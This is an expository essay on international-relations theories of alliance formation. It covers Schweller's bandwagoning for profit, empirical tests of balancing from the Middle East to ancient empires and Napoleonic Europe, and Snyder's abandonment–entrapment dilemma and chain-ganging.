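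Distrust among the balancers need not weaken them while the common threat lasts. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, modelled rivals who ally against a shared enemy and found that their rivalry makes them commit more resources and leave less of the fighting to each other. When the alliance is unstable, the weaker ally commits a larger proportion of its resources, whereas in the economist Mancur Olson's classic result the stronger ally does. If this also holds for three allies, D would commit a larger share of its 15 to fighting A than B would of its 25.

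## Bandwagoning for profit

The states in these models all want the same thing, whether resources or survival. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* instead assumes that states want different things. A state that balances is trying to keep what it has, and it makes large sacrifices to do so. A state that bandwagons, he thinks, is usually trying to get something it doesn't have, and expects to get it with little sacrifice. Because the motives differ, a satisfied state may never consider bandwagoning, while a dissatisfied one may do it without feeling threatened. Schweller considers aggression, rather than bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing, since states balance in response to aggression.

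### What Walt's cases leave out

Waltz used "bandwagoning" to mean joining the stronger coalition. Walt redefined it as aligning with the source of danger, which Schweller thinks is closer to capitulation. In ordinary English, people climb on a bandwagon without being threatened, because it looks likely to win.

Walt's comparison also leaves out unthreatened states because, by his definitions, only a threatened state can balance or bandwagon. He drew much of his evidence from the Middle East and Southwest Asia after 1945, where every state he examined faced an external threat. Yet he named a share of the spoils as a motive for bandwagoning, and gave Mussolini's declaration of war on France in 1940 as an example. Mussolini mainly wanted territory, not safety from Germany, so the example doesn't fit Walt's definition of bandwagoning.

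It is not very surprising that threatened states usually balance. Schweller, borrowing a comparison from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, likens it to people running out of a burning house. A harder test would be whether states balance against an aggressor that isn't yet threatening them.

This criticism is sound, but it doesn't show that bandwagoning for gain is common. Schweller collected examples from five centuries without counting the times a state turned down a share of the spoils. Walt had also tested one kind of inducement, and found that economic and military aid from the superpowers had little effect by itself on which side Middle Eastern states took. However, aid is a much smaller reward than territory, and the superpowers had little territory to offer.

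### Four kinds of bandwagoning

Schweller uses the term "jackal bandwagoning" for joining a rising aggressor to get a share of what it takes. In August 1805 Bavaria promised Napoleon 20,000 troops, and he promised to increase the power and splendour of its ruling house. Within five months Bavaria's ruler had become a king and gained the Tyrol from Austria. Greed was probably not the only motive, because Austria had tried to acquire Bavaria before and invaded it that September. Jackal bandwagoning makes the system less stable because each state that joins strengthens the aggressor.

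States pile on when they join a war whose outcome is already clear. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945, after the Allies had decided that only countries that had entered the war by 1 March could attend the founding conference of the United Nations. Schweller thinks piling on makes the system more stable when the winners want to preserve the existing order. But he says the Allies coerced Turkey, and earlier in the article he insists that coerced support is capitulation, not bandwagoning.

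States may also join a side because they think it is the wave of the future. During the Cold War, many poorer countries turned to communism because they thought it had benefited the Soviet Union and China and expected the same for themselves. Schweller claims that the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won the Soviet Union more followers than its military pressure could, but he doesn't name these followers. He sees the spread of liberal democracy after 1989 as the same process, with a more stabilising result. However, much of this is imitation, and a country can copy another's institutions without taking its side in a war.

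Contagion begins with an outside event and spreads among closely connected neighbours. American presidents feared contagion when they compared countries to falling dominoes, but Schweller points out that it can also spread peace. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization reached an agreement in 1993, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were reportedly seeking their own. Jordan signed a peace treaty in October 1994, but Syria's talks with Israel broke down in 2000.

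Each state that joins a bandwagon gives others more reason to join, which systems theorists call positive feedback. Suppose a power with 40 per cent of all resources persuades one with 15 per cent to join it. The coalition now has 55 per cent, so an undecided third state has more reason to join and less chance of resisting successfully. When states balance, the same growth alarms the third state and it joins the other side, which is negative feedback. The leader of a bandwagon may also have to keep winning. Napoleon thought his power would fail unless he supported it with new victories.

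### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller proposes a theory he calls balance of interests as an alternative to balancing against power or threat. It compares x, how much a state would sacrifice to gain what it wants, with y, how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has. A state is broadly satisfied with the status quo if x − y is negative and revisionist if it is positive. The four types in the table are Schweller's, but the scores, from 0 to 10, are invented.

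| Type | x (to gain) | y (to keep) | x − y | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Balances, or passes the buck |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | 9 | 7 | +2 | Joins a wolf, or a lion that is about to win |
| Wolf | 10 | 1 | +9 | Attacks, whatever the risk |

Lions are satisfied great powers that resist wolves because no other states are strong enough to. Lambs are weak or internally divided states. A lamb that keeps its distance hopes the wolf will attack it last, by which time the wolf may be exhausted or stronger states may have had to fight. Wolves don't bandwagon, because they lead the coalitions that jackals and lambs join.

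The single scale loses information. A state with scores of 9 and 10 would also come out at −1, beside the lamb, although it would fight hard both to expand and to defend itself. The jackal is also hard to place, because Schweller says that it would accept even greater losses to expand than to defend itself, but also that it avoids risk and takes a share of what others have conquered. It would be simpler to define a jackal as a state that wants more but will take it only when it expects to lose little by doing so.

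Schweller argues that the stability of the international system depends on whether satisfied states are stronger than revisionist ones, not on how evenly power is distributed. This explains the Concert of Europe better than Waltz's theory does. After 1815 all the great powers accepted the settlement, so they had little reason to balance against one another. Rynning and Ringsmose similarly argue in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?* that modern realists, who explain world politics by states' competition for power and security, tend to assume that states are either all satisfied or all revisionist. This assumption makes it hard to explain how an international order changes.

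### The coalition around Germany, 1938–41

Hitler attracted partners by helping them to take what they already wanted.

| Partner | What it stood to gain | What Germany got |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Southern Slovakia and Ruthenia in 1938–39, northern Transylvania in 1940 | A loyal ally, which left the League of Nations in 1939 |
| Soviet Union | Eastern Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Bessarabia | Neutrality and raw materials |
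| Italy | Dominance in the Mediterranean | A second enemy for Britain and France |
| Japan | French and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia | A threat to distract the United States |
| Bulgaria | Southern Dobruja in 1940, Macedonia and western Thrace in 1941 | A route for German troops into Greece |

Germany gave up little by making these offers, because most of the land belonged to its victims or to weaker neighbours. In 1940 Romania lost territory to the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria. It then joined Germany's side for protection from all three, although Germany had helped to create the danger they posed.

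Schweller points out that a leader stronger than its opponents needs its partners only to stay out of a rival coalition, not to contribute armies. Germany's most valuable gain from this policy was Soviet neutrality, which allowed it to concentrate its forces against France in May 1940 instead of fighting on two fronts, as it had in 1914. Germany's victory over France attracted Japan, which had been neutral in the European war. "Don't miss the bus" became a popular phrase in Japan, and in September the country signed an alliance with Germany and Italy.

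Being a jackal was dangerous. Poland seized a district of Czechoslovakia in October 1938, while Germany was dismembering that country, and within a year Germany and the Soviet Union had divided Poland between them. Germany later attacked the Soviet Union too. Stalin had made the kind of deal described in the previous section, with a stronger partner that nobody could force to keep it.

Schweller attributes the collapse to Hitler's decisions to attack the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declare war on the United States that December, which created the only coalition that could defeat him. The account is persuasive for the Soviet Union, which was still delivering supplies to Germany when the invasion began. The two had quarrelled over Finland and Bulgaria in November 1940, but Hitler had already told his generals in July that he intended to attack, so the division of the spoils was probably not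 the main cause. The account is weaker for the United States. Schweller quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's remark that both powers "asked only to be left alone", but by autumn 1941 the Americans were supplying Britain and their navy was fighting German submarines in the Atlantic.

Germany and its partners also fought poorly together. Italy invaded Greece in October 1940 without consulting Germany, which later had to rescue the Italians. Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union in April 1941 and stayed out when Germany invaded two months later. States that join a coalition for their own gain have little reason to fight for their partners' goals. Hitler's offers were therefore much better at preventing a hostile coalition than at building an effective one of his own.

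### The replies of Walt and Waltz

In 1997 the *American Political Science Review* published an exchange about all three theories. John Vasquez began it by arguing that realists' repeated amendments to their theories were a sign of a "degenerating" research programme (Vasquez, 1997). *The Debate on Realist Paradigm as a Progressive or Degenerative Research Program* (Chen, 2003) illustrates his complaint with a coin toss that realists win either way. If states balance, Waltz is right, and if they bandwagon, Schweller is right, so no evidence can count against realism.

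In *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) replied that disagreement is essential to progress and that Vasquez had mistaken it for decay. According to Chen, Walt added that when two theories conflict, one of them may be wrong. This is a good answer to Vasquez, since Walt and Schweller make different, testable predictions, but it doesn't address Schweller's complaint about the choice of cases.

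Waltz defended his theory on different grounds. He had already argued in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996) that adding threats or motives to his theory would produce a different theory, not a sharper version of the same one. In *Evaluating Theories*, part of the 1997 exchange, he argued that the test of a theory is explanation, not prediction. According to Chen, Waltz's example of a state that suffered for ignoring the balance was Italy, which should have resisted Germany but joined it and lost control of its own policy.

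Schweller had explained Italy's defeat differently in 1994. He thought Mussolini's mistake was ending up on the weaker side, which happened once the United States entered the war. The timing supports Waltz's explanation, because Italy already depended on German help in Greece and North Africa by the spring of 1941. But Italy might have done badly on either side. A Law & Liberty review of John Gooch's *Mussolini's War* describes a country that was economically weak and militarily overstretched from the beginning, yet was fighting on nearly half a dozen fronts by autumn 1942. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, kept his country out of the war and ruled until 1975, which suggests Mussolini's best choice may have been to join neither side.

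In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer objected to Waltz's defence. He argued that if Waltz's theory can't predict how great powers behave, it probably can't predict outcomes that depend on their behaviour. He thought the theory's main value was as advice about how states should act.

Schweller took a more conciliatory position in *New Realist Research on Alliances* (1997) than he had in 1994. He described such research as refining Waltz's claim about balancing rather than refuting it. According to Chen, Schweller said that states both balance and bandwagon, and that the useful question is when they do each. His answer was that states tend to bandwagon when they face no threat.

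### Knowing a state's aims before it acts

To predict who will bandwagon for gain, a researcher has to identify the revisionist states in advance. Schweller defines them as states that will use force to change the status quo, but nobody can be certain that a state will use force until it has. He classes France in the 1930s as a lamb that bandwagoned with Hitler, although France declared war on Germany in 1939. The label seems to reflect France's defeat in 1940 more than its policy before then.

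Leaders' statements about their aims are no more reliable than their statements about threats. In 1940 Stalin told the British ambassador that the old balance of power had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would work to prevent its return. Schweller treats this as evidence of Stalin's aims, but Stalin may have been trying to reassure Hitler, since the Soviet government gave the Germans an account of the conversation.

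Territorial claims again predict alignment better. Hungary lost about two-thirds of its territory after the First World War and openly wanted much of it back. Romania, which had gained a large part of that territory, allied with France to keep it. From these facts alone, a researcher in 1930 could have predicted that a revisionist Germany would attract Hungary first, which fits Schweller's theory well.

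It does less well with Italy. In 1934 Mussolini sent troops to the Austrian border to deter a Nazi takeover of Austria, and in 1935 he joined Britain and France in condemning German rearmament. A researcher might reasonably have classed Italy as satisfied, at least in Europe. Then Italy invaded Ethiopia, Britain and France supported sanctions against it, and by the end of 1936 Mussolini had aligned himself with Hitler. His ambitions may not have changed much in those two years, but Germany, unlike Britain and France, was willing to support them.

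## How often states have balanced

Scholars can find support for almost any theory in Italy's behaviour between 1934 and 1936, so several researchers have studied whole regions or centuries instead. Their answers differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Some count the alliances that states formed, while others look for coalitions of great powers against a single leading state, or ask whether one state came to dominate the rest.

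### Alliances in the Middle East

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* examines 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, involving 86 decisions by individual governments. Walt classified each decision by whether the state allied with or against the power that most threatened it. He found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, that the few states that bandwagoned were nearly all weak and isolated, and that ideology mattered less than a shared enemy in the choice of allies.

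A survey of alliances leaves out the states that stayed out of them, so it makes balancing look more common than it was. Suppose a strong power threatens ten states. Three ally against it, one sides with it and six pass the buck by staying out. The survey would record three of four states balancing, although only three of the ten did.

Later work on the region has given ideology more weight than Walt did. The political scientist Gregory Gause argued that rulers in and around the Persian Gulf chose allies to keep themselves in power, and that they feared hostile ideas from abroad as well as armies. *Honoring F. Gregory Gause, III’s scholarship at an Age of Upheaval* (2026) concludes that this explains otherwise puzzling choices by Jordan, Syria and Saudi Arabia between 1971 and 1991. For example, Jordan refused to join the American-led coalition when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, although it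 was Iraq's much weaker neighbour and might have been expected to fear it. Many Jordanians supported Iraq, and King Hussein could have lost his throne by fighting it. His choice could also be called balancing against enemies at home, but that definition would count almost any choice of allies as balancing.

### Armies and navies

Jack Levy and William Thompson studied the last five centuries of great-power politics in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007). They report that great powers regularly balanced against a land power that came close to dominating Europe, but not against a weaker leading land power. The chance of a balancing coalition therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is. This is narrower than Waltz's claim that secondary states flock to the weaker side, since for much of the time the state with Europe's strongest army faced no balancing coalition.

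In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that balancing was much rarer in the global maritime system than in Europe. As the leading state's share of sea power rose, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller. Great powers allied with the leading state more often than against it, and in larger groups.

The explanation starts with the fact that a large army can cross a frontier, occupy territory and depose a government. A navy can do much less of this by itself, and the states with the best navies have usually had small armies. Levy and Thompson add that the leading sea power, such as the Netherlands in the seventeenth century or Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, is usually also the leading economy and wants markets more than other great powers' land. Those powers may resent its terms of trade, but they have good reasons to side with it: protection against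 a dangerous neighbour, access to its commerce, or a share of the spoils if it looks likely to win a war.

The argument works best for relations between great powers. Indians had little reason to think British sea power harmless, because the navy protected the routes by which Britain conquered and held their country. Great powers also occasionally combined against Britain. During the American War of Independence, it fought France, Spain and the Netherlands at once. Such coalitions may still have been rare, but this one shows that an ocean and an interest in trade don't guarantee safety from them.

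The evidence covers five centuries but only a handful of leading sea powers, so if Britain was unusual, its long period of leadership could account for much of the pattern. Counting coalitions also misses internal balancing, such as the battle fleet that Germany built before 1914 largely to challenge Britain's. That fleet fits another part of the theory, which holds that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers.

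Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, still defends the distinction and uses it to interpret today's competition among the great powers. The distinction may also matter for a state that leads in AI, since other states would have to decide whether its lead threatened their territory or mainly their markets.

### Did Europe balance against Napoleon?

If European powers reliably balance against a land power close to hegemony, they should have balanced against Napoleon. Historians and political scientists have long disagreed with each other about whether they did.

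The historian Paul Schroeder opened this debate in 1994 with a review of some three centuries of European politics. He concluded that states had often preferred something other than balancing. Some hid, by declaring neutrality or otherwise keeping out of the way. Others tried to "transcend" the conflict by seeking a legal or institutional solution. In 1785, for instance, some of the smallest German states appealed to international law and tried to form their own union because they couldn't stop Austria or Prussia by force. Schroeder also found that most states did not balance against France between 1600 and 1713. Even William III of England, whom many accounts present as Louis XIV's great opponent, made a deal with him to divide the Spanish inheritance.

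The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman answered Schroeder in *History vs. Neo-realism*, an exchange of letters (Elman, Elman and Schroeder 1995). They accepted that his evidence was a problem for Waltz, who expected balancing to be the general tendency. But they argued that Waltz's theory also allows for failures to balance, because great powers may pass the buck to one another and domestic politics may prevent a government from responding to a threat. Other realists, such as Robert Gilpin, never expected regular balancing. They thought international politics was mostly a succession of hegemons, which weaker states seldom challenge because they expect to lose.

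Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, objects that a long hegemony would confirm this defence just as well as balancing would, which is similar to Vasquez's objection to realism in general. Waltz's own claim is still testable, though, and the Elmans read Schroeder's evidence as counting against it. That evidence is limited because Schroeder illustrated a variety of behaviour without calculating how often each kind occurred, and three centuries of diplomacy contain plenty of examples for either side.

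Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, argued that Napoleon threatened the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1989. States balanced against the Soviet Union, but not against Napoleon until 1813. The usual explanation would be that buck-passing was easier in the Napoleonic system, which had several great powers, than in the Cold War system, which had two. Rosecrance and Lo rejected this explanation because they thought that power was not really divided between two states in either period, and that both periods had one main source of threat.

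Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replied that their analysis began too late. He treated the wars of 1792 to 1815 as one struggle, because revolutionary France had pursued much the same aims in the Low Countries and on its eastern borders before Napoleon took power. Britain assembled a coalition in 1793 that included Austria, Prussia, Spain, Portugal, the Dutch and Naples. Whiteneck counted five British-led coalitions by 1815, although historians usually list seven coalitions against France. He argued that many of the states that sided with France did so after threats or defeats, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would have chosen freely.

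For Austria, the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. Austria was at war with France in 14 of the 24 calendar years from 1792 to 1815, but in only 5 of the 15 from 1798 to 1812. It also lost repeatedly, and in 1812 it supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. A count by years would understate Austria's willingness to balance, because in several of the years when it wasn't fighting France it was recovering from a failed attempt to balance.

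Prussia is much harder for Whiteneck to explain. It made peace with France in 1795 and stayed neutral for eleven years, while Austria fought two more wars. In 1806 it accepted Hanover from Napoleon, although the territory belonged to the British king. France had not conquered Prussia, so this was at least partly a choice.

A possible reason is that Prussia had dangerous neighbours besides France. It left the war while it was dividing what remained of Poland with Austria and Russia, and it wanted troops in the east. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, builds a general theory from this kind of problem. A state that balances against a would-be hegemon uses up forces it might need against its neighbours, and it gives those neighbours the chance to ally with the hegemon. If it bandwagons, it gains protection against them but makes hegemony more likely. The state should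 choose the policy with the smaller risk, and mix the two if both risks are high.

Frendem tested the theory on European great powers between 1683 and 1913 and reports that it predicts individual states' choices well. This is an advance on theories that assume each state faces one main threat. But assessing the size of each risk takes a good deal of judgement, and a researcher who already knows which side Austria or Prussia took may find it hard to do this independently.

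Whiteneck thinks that states which joined Britain were balancing against France in the short term, but that over several decades they were also bandwagoning with the emerging leader of world trade. They had no reason to keep the coalition small, because no one could be sure how much force would be enough. Riker also expected uncertainty to make coalitions larger. If Whiteneck is right, the coalitions against Napoleon support both of Levy and Thompson's findings, because the great powers opposed the strongest army and sided with the strongest navy. They also show why counts of balancing and bandwagoning can disagree, since the same alliance can be classed as either, depending on which of the two powers the researcher treats as the leader.

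### Eight systems beyond modern Europe

All this evidence, like balance-of-power theory itself, comes from Europe or from a global system that Europe largely created. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) points out that European evidence could refute the theory or confirm that it applies to Europe, but can't confirm that it applies anywhere else. Waltz, however, had claimed that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

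*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years, including the ancient Middle East, Greece, India and China, the rise of Rome, the Americas before and during European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors asked whether states usually responded to a potential hegemon by balancing, and whether power was usually divided among at least two great powers as a result. They found no general tendency towards balance, as some systems remained divided for centuries while others fell under a single power.

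States did try to balance in many of these cases. In 853 BC a coalition of kings from Syria and its neighbours, including the rulers of Damascus and Israel, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar and seems to have slowed its advance. The coalition didn't last, and about a dozen years later a new king of Israel paid tribute to Assyria. In the 730s the king of Judah paid the Assyrians to attack Damascus and Israel, which were threatening him. Each state had a reason to leave the resistance to others, or to use the hegemon against a closer enemy. Wohlforth and colleagues describe this as a failure of collective action, and the same problem delayed the coalition against Napoleon.

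Whether a conqueror becomes a hegemon depends on how well it can use what it conquers. A king who only collects tribute has to return with an army whenever a province stops paying. Assyria became much stronger in the eighth century BC after it replaced many local rulers with its own governors. The Chinese state of Qin went further, appointing officials to run the territory it took and taxing and conscripting the inhabitants for its next war. Its rivals formed several alliances, but Qin bought off or frightened individual members, and by 221 BC it had conquered them all. In formal models of balancing, a winner usually adds the loser's resources to its own. For most of history this was the hardest part of becoming a hegemon, and the difficulty may have protected more states than their allies did.

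A region can remain balanced if new powers keep entering from its edges, as Russia did in Europe and the United States did later, but an outsider can also take over. Around 200 BC, Rhodes and Pergamon feared the kings of Macedon and of the Seleucid empire and asked Rome for help, a clear case of balancing. Rome defeated both kings within about a decade, after which nobody in the Greek world was strong enough to balance against Rome.

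The eight cases show that balancing often fails, not that states seldom try it. This is a more serious problem for Waltz, since he cared mainly about the result. It is less clear how far the cases apply to the present. Ancient governments had no railways or nuclear weapons, and few of their subjects had a national identity that would make them resist foreign rule. All of these could make a modern hegemony easier or harder to build. The records are also very uneven. Much of what we know about Assyria's enemies comes from Assyrian kings' boasts about defeating them.

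### The missing coalition against the United States

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Waltz's theory implied that other major powers would eventually combine against the United States. Wohlforth found that no such coalition formed in the following decade. American allies in Europe and Japan kept their alliances with the United States.

One explanation is that the United States was too far ahead. Fiammenghi describes the relation between power and security as a curve with three stages. A weak state becomes safer as it grows, because it can deter enemies and attract allies. Beyond a certain point, further growth makes it less safe, because its allies defect and its opponents mobilise. If it grows far enough, though, no coalition could defeat it, and the other states have to bandwagon. In 2000, on Wohlforth's figures, the United States accounted for about 57 per cent of the military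 spending of the seven leading powers. If spending measured power exactly, the other six combined could not have matched it.

The curve also fits the changing responses to Napoleon fairly well, but its thresholds are hard to locate. Unless a researcher specifies them in advance, the absence of a coalition can always be explained by saying that the leader is either too weak to be worth opposing or too strong to oppose.

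Levy and Thompson see little puzzle in the lack of a coalition against the United States, since it is a sea power that trades with the other great powers and doesn't want their land. If fear of losing prevented a coalition, as the other explanation holds, a decline in American power should encourage one, but if the United States simply didn't threaten its allies' territory, most of them should stay.

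So far American allies have mostly stayed. China's rise has narrowed the American lead considerably since 2000, yet Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, both in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Levy and Thompson would expect this, as would Walt, because a land power was attacking its neighbour. But the advantage of being a sea power is not permanent. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. If the theory is right, such territorial demands should worry American allies far more than the size of the American navy.

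Another response to the missing coalition was to look for milder forms of balancing. French foreign minister Hubert Védrine said in 1999 that his country's whole foreign policy aimed at a world of several poles. Scholars such as Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that governments were engaged in soft balancing against the United States. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander answered that such behaviour was no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. As Kaufman and colleagues summarise it, the critics' complaint is that scholars who believe balancing tends to occur mistakenly conclude that whatever is happening now must be balancing.

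In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) proposed separating why states balance from whether power ends up balanced, two questions that this dispute had treated as one. This distinction lets scholars reasonably include unusual kinds of balancing, though Nexon would drop the labels "hard" and "soft". But after reviewing four books on the subject, Nexon concluded that strong versions of balance-of-power theory did not fit the evidence. A weak version might fit, but only if it gave up the link between what states do and how the system turns out.

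The remaining possibility is that balancing against the United States has come late. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato 2015) strengthens this argument by focusing on arms rather than alliances. It finds that over the past two centuries great powers have typically avoided balancing through alliances, but have consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. China has done both since the 1990s, and its navy now has more ships than the American one. China has also moved closer to Russia, but the two have no treaty that obliges them to defend each other. On this view, the lack of a grand coalition against the United States does not mean that states have failed to balance.

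This seems the best defence of Waltz, but states arm for many reasons, and a state preparing for conquest buys much the same weapons as one preparing to resist it. Germany rearmed faster than its neighbours in the 1930s, and few would call that balancing. Parent and Rosato's finding seems to conflict with Levy and Thompson's frequent European coalitions largely because the two studies use different definitions and periods. Parent and Rosato looked for firm peacetime alliances since 1816, while many of the famous coalitions against a would-be hegemon formed earlier, or only once a war was under way.

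| Study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Walt on the Middle East | Threatened states that formed alliances usually balanced | How many threatened states stayed out of alliances |
| Levy and Thompson on land power | Great powers combined against European leaders that came close to hegemony | Whether states outside Europe do the same |
| Levy and Thompson on sea power | Great powers allied with the leading sea power more than against it | How weaker societies responded, or whether a few unusual leaders explain the pattern |
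| Schroeder on Europe | States had many alternatives to balancing and often used them | How often they chose each one |
| Rosecrance and Lo on Napoleon | A grave threat did not produce an effective coalition for years | Whether states were unwilling to balance or had tried and lost |
| Whiteneck on Napoleon | Many of France's partners had fought it first | Why Prussia stayed neutral for so long |
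| Frendem on great powers, 1683–1913 | Threatening neighbours can make bandwagoning reasonable | Whether someone who didn't know the outcome would rate the threats the same way |
| Wohlforth and colleagues on eight systems | Anarchy does not reliably produce a balance | How likely hegemony is among modern states |
| Parent and Rosato on arming | Great powers keep up with their rivals even without allies | Whether a particular build-up is meant for defence or conquest |

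## The fear of being abandoned and the fear of being dragged in

A state that has chosen a side must still decide how firmly to support its partners. It may lose them if it does too little, or end up fighting their wars if it does too much. Snyder (1984) based a theory on these two fears in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. Abandonment includes an ally changing sides, cancelling a treaty or failing to come to its partner's aid. Entrapment means having to fight in an ally's conflict over interests the state doesn't share, or shares only in part.

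Snyder first asked why peaceful states have alliances at all. If no state were aggressive, all of them would be safe without allies and could avoid the burdens of alliance. But under anarchy no state can be sure the others are peaceful, so each looks for partners. His reasoning assumes that the states are about equally strong and that an attacker could win before its victim found allies, which he thought had been true since about 1870.

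### Support, restraint and the adversary

Snyder's table of consequences covers four policies, because anything a state does for its ally also affects the adversary. This is a shortened version.

| Policy | What it may achieve | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Support the ally firmly | The ally stays, and others see that the state is loyal | The ally takes more risks, the state loses influence over it and can't easily change sides, and the opposing allies draw together |
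| Support the ally weakly | The ally is more careful, the state keeps its influence and its other options, and the opposing alliance may loosen | The ally may leave, and others see that the state is disloyal |
| Stand firm against the adversary | The adversary backs off, and the state looks resolute | The adversary feels threatened and responds in kind |
| Conciliate the adversary | Tension falls, and the two may settle their dispute | The adversary takes it for weakness and demands more |

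Supporting an ally usually means standing firm against its enemy, and conciliating that enemy usually alarms the ally. A vague promise gives a state more influence over its ally, because the ally can't take help for granted, but a firm, public promise does more to deter an adversary. A government could tell its ally one thing and its adversary another, but this works only if neither finds out what the other was told.

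Which fear is stronger depends largely on how much each ally needs the other. A state that can't defend itself and has no other possible partners will accept a lot to avoid abandonment, especially when tension with the adversary is high. A stronger ally needs less direct help but may have a strategic interest in its partner's survival. In 1914 Germany could defend itself against Russia, but not so easily if Russia had conquered Austria-Hungary first. An explicit treaty makes abandonment less likely, but it also leaves fewer excuses for staying out of an ally's war.

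A state's fear of abandonment also depends on how its ally has behaved in the past. In 1911 Russia gave France only lukewarm support in a confrontation with Germany over Morocco. According to Christensen and Snyder, the French concluded that abandonment was a worse danger than a war in the Balkans. When Austria-Hungary partly mobilised in November 1912 to restrain Serbia, the French seemed keener than the Russians on a military response. Russia's stocks were too low for a war, and its diplomats repeatedly tried to get the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, to say that he wouldn't support a war over Serbia. He told the Russian ambassador that if Russia fought, France would too.

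France took the opposite approach with Britain, pressing for a firmer promise instead of offering more itself. Snyder attributes the difference to dependence. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, but France was in the stronger position with Britain.

### Several great powers or two

Snyder expected the dilemma to be worse in a system with several great powers, because allies of similar strength badly need one another and each may find another partner. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before 1914, understood that Germany felt encircled by Britain, France and Russia, but he did little to reassure it because he feared losing France and Russia. He also refused to promise France that Britain would fight. In the crisis of July 1914, he warned Germany clearly only when it was too late to affect German decisions. Historians still disagree about whether an earlier statement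 that Britain would fight, or that it would stay out, would have prevented the war.

*The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) combined Snyder's separate analyses of allies and adversaries in one game. A challenger makes a demand of a weaker state, the protégé, which can give in or resist. If it resists, its defender decides whether to support it. If the defender supports it, the challenger either backs down or fights. Without that support, the protégé has to give in and may then break with its defender.

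In Zagare and Kilgour's numerical illustration, the defender values a war at 1, losing the protégé at 0, and a protégé that gives in but remains loyal at 2. If the defender is certain that the challenger will fight, it should support the protégé only when the chance of otherwise losing it is more than half. A protégé that can credibly threaten to leave can therefore count on help. If its threat is weaker, the defender does best to leave both the challenger and the protégé unsure of its support, as Grey did. But this strategy always fails against a challenger that would rather fight than back down, which is how Zagare and Kilgour describe Germany in 1914.

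When there are two superpowers, the smaller allies have nowhere else to go, and the superpower has too much at stake to leave them. Snyder thought this was a major reason NATO's members quarrelled so freely in the early 1980s. In 1982 the United States imposed sanctions on European firms that were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and the British and French governments ordered their firms to deliver anyway, but no country left the alliance. The Europeans feared both being abandoned and being dragged in. Their governments had agreed in 1979 to accept new American missiles, partly to ensure that the United States would defend them, and many of their citizens then protested that the missiles could drag them into a nuclear war.

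Snyder was right that NATO would survive these disputes. However, he thought the members' security interests would have held it together even without cultural affinity. NATO has now outlived the Soviet Union by 35 years, so habit, shared institutions and similar political systems probably count for more than he allowed.

### Chain gangs

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (not the Snyder of the alliance security dilemma) studied chain-ganging, an extreme form of entrapment in which states depend so heavily on their allies that when one goes to war, the rest have to follow. Waltz had argued that a system of several great powers is prone to both chain-ganging and its opposite, buck-passing, but he hadn't explained when to expect each.

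Christensen and Snyder took the missing variable from Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which argued that states are less secure when attackers have the advantage over defenders. If leaders think attackers win quickly, they have to help an ally at once or it may be defeated. If they think defenders have the advantage, they can pass the buck to other states, as Britain did in the 1930s, because they expect the aggressor to be exhausted even if it wins. With only two great powers, neither pattern should appear, because no ally is essential and no other state is strong enough to resist the aggressor in their place.

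Leaders act on what they believe about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and Christensen and Snyder think they were wrong before both world wars. Before 1914 they overrated attack because they remembered several short European wars and because generals who favoured attack were under little civilian control. Germany's Schlieffen Plan sent most of its army against France first, so Germany relied on Austria-Hungary to help hold off the Russians and could not let it collapse. Russia invaded East Prussia before it was ready, to draw German troops away from France. By the late 1930s leaders remembered the trenches and held back, although conditions favoured the attacker much more than they had in 1914.

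Christensen and Snyder also considered other explanations for the difference. Some scholars blame the lack of an alliance in the 1930s on distrust between France and the communist Soviet Union, but republican France had allied with the tsar. Others point out that the Soviet Union had no border with Germany, but it acquired one in September 1939 and Stalin still left the fighting to others.

The theory was designed to explain these two cases, so its fit with them is weak evidence. It doesn't fit all the allies of 1914. Italy and Romania had treaties with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but both stayed neutral and later joined the other side. Christensen and Snyder could answer that neither country needed Austria-Hungary to survive. The Soviet Union is also an awkward case for them, because the Red Army's 1936 regulations called for deep offensives, yet Stalin passed the buck.

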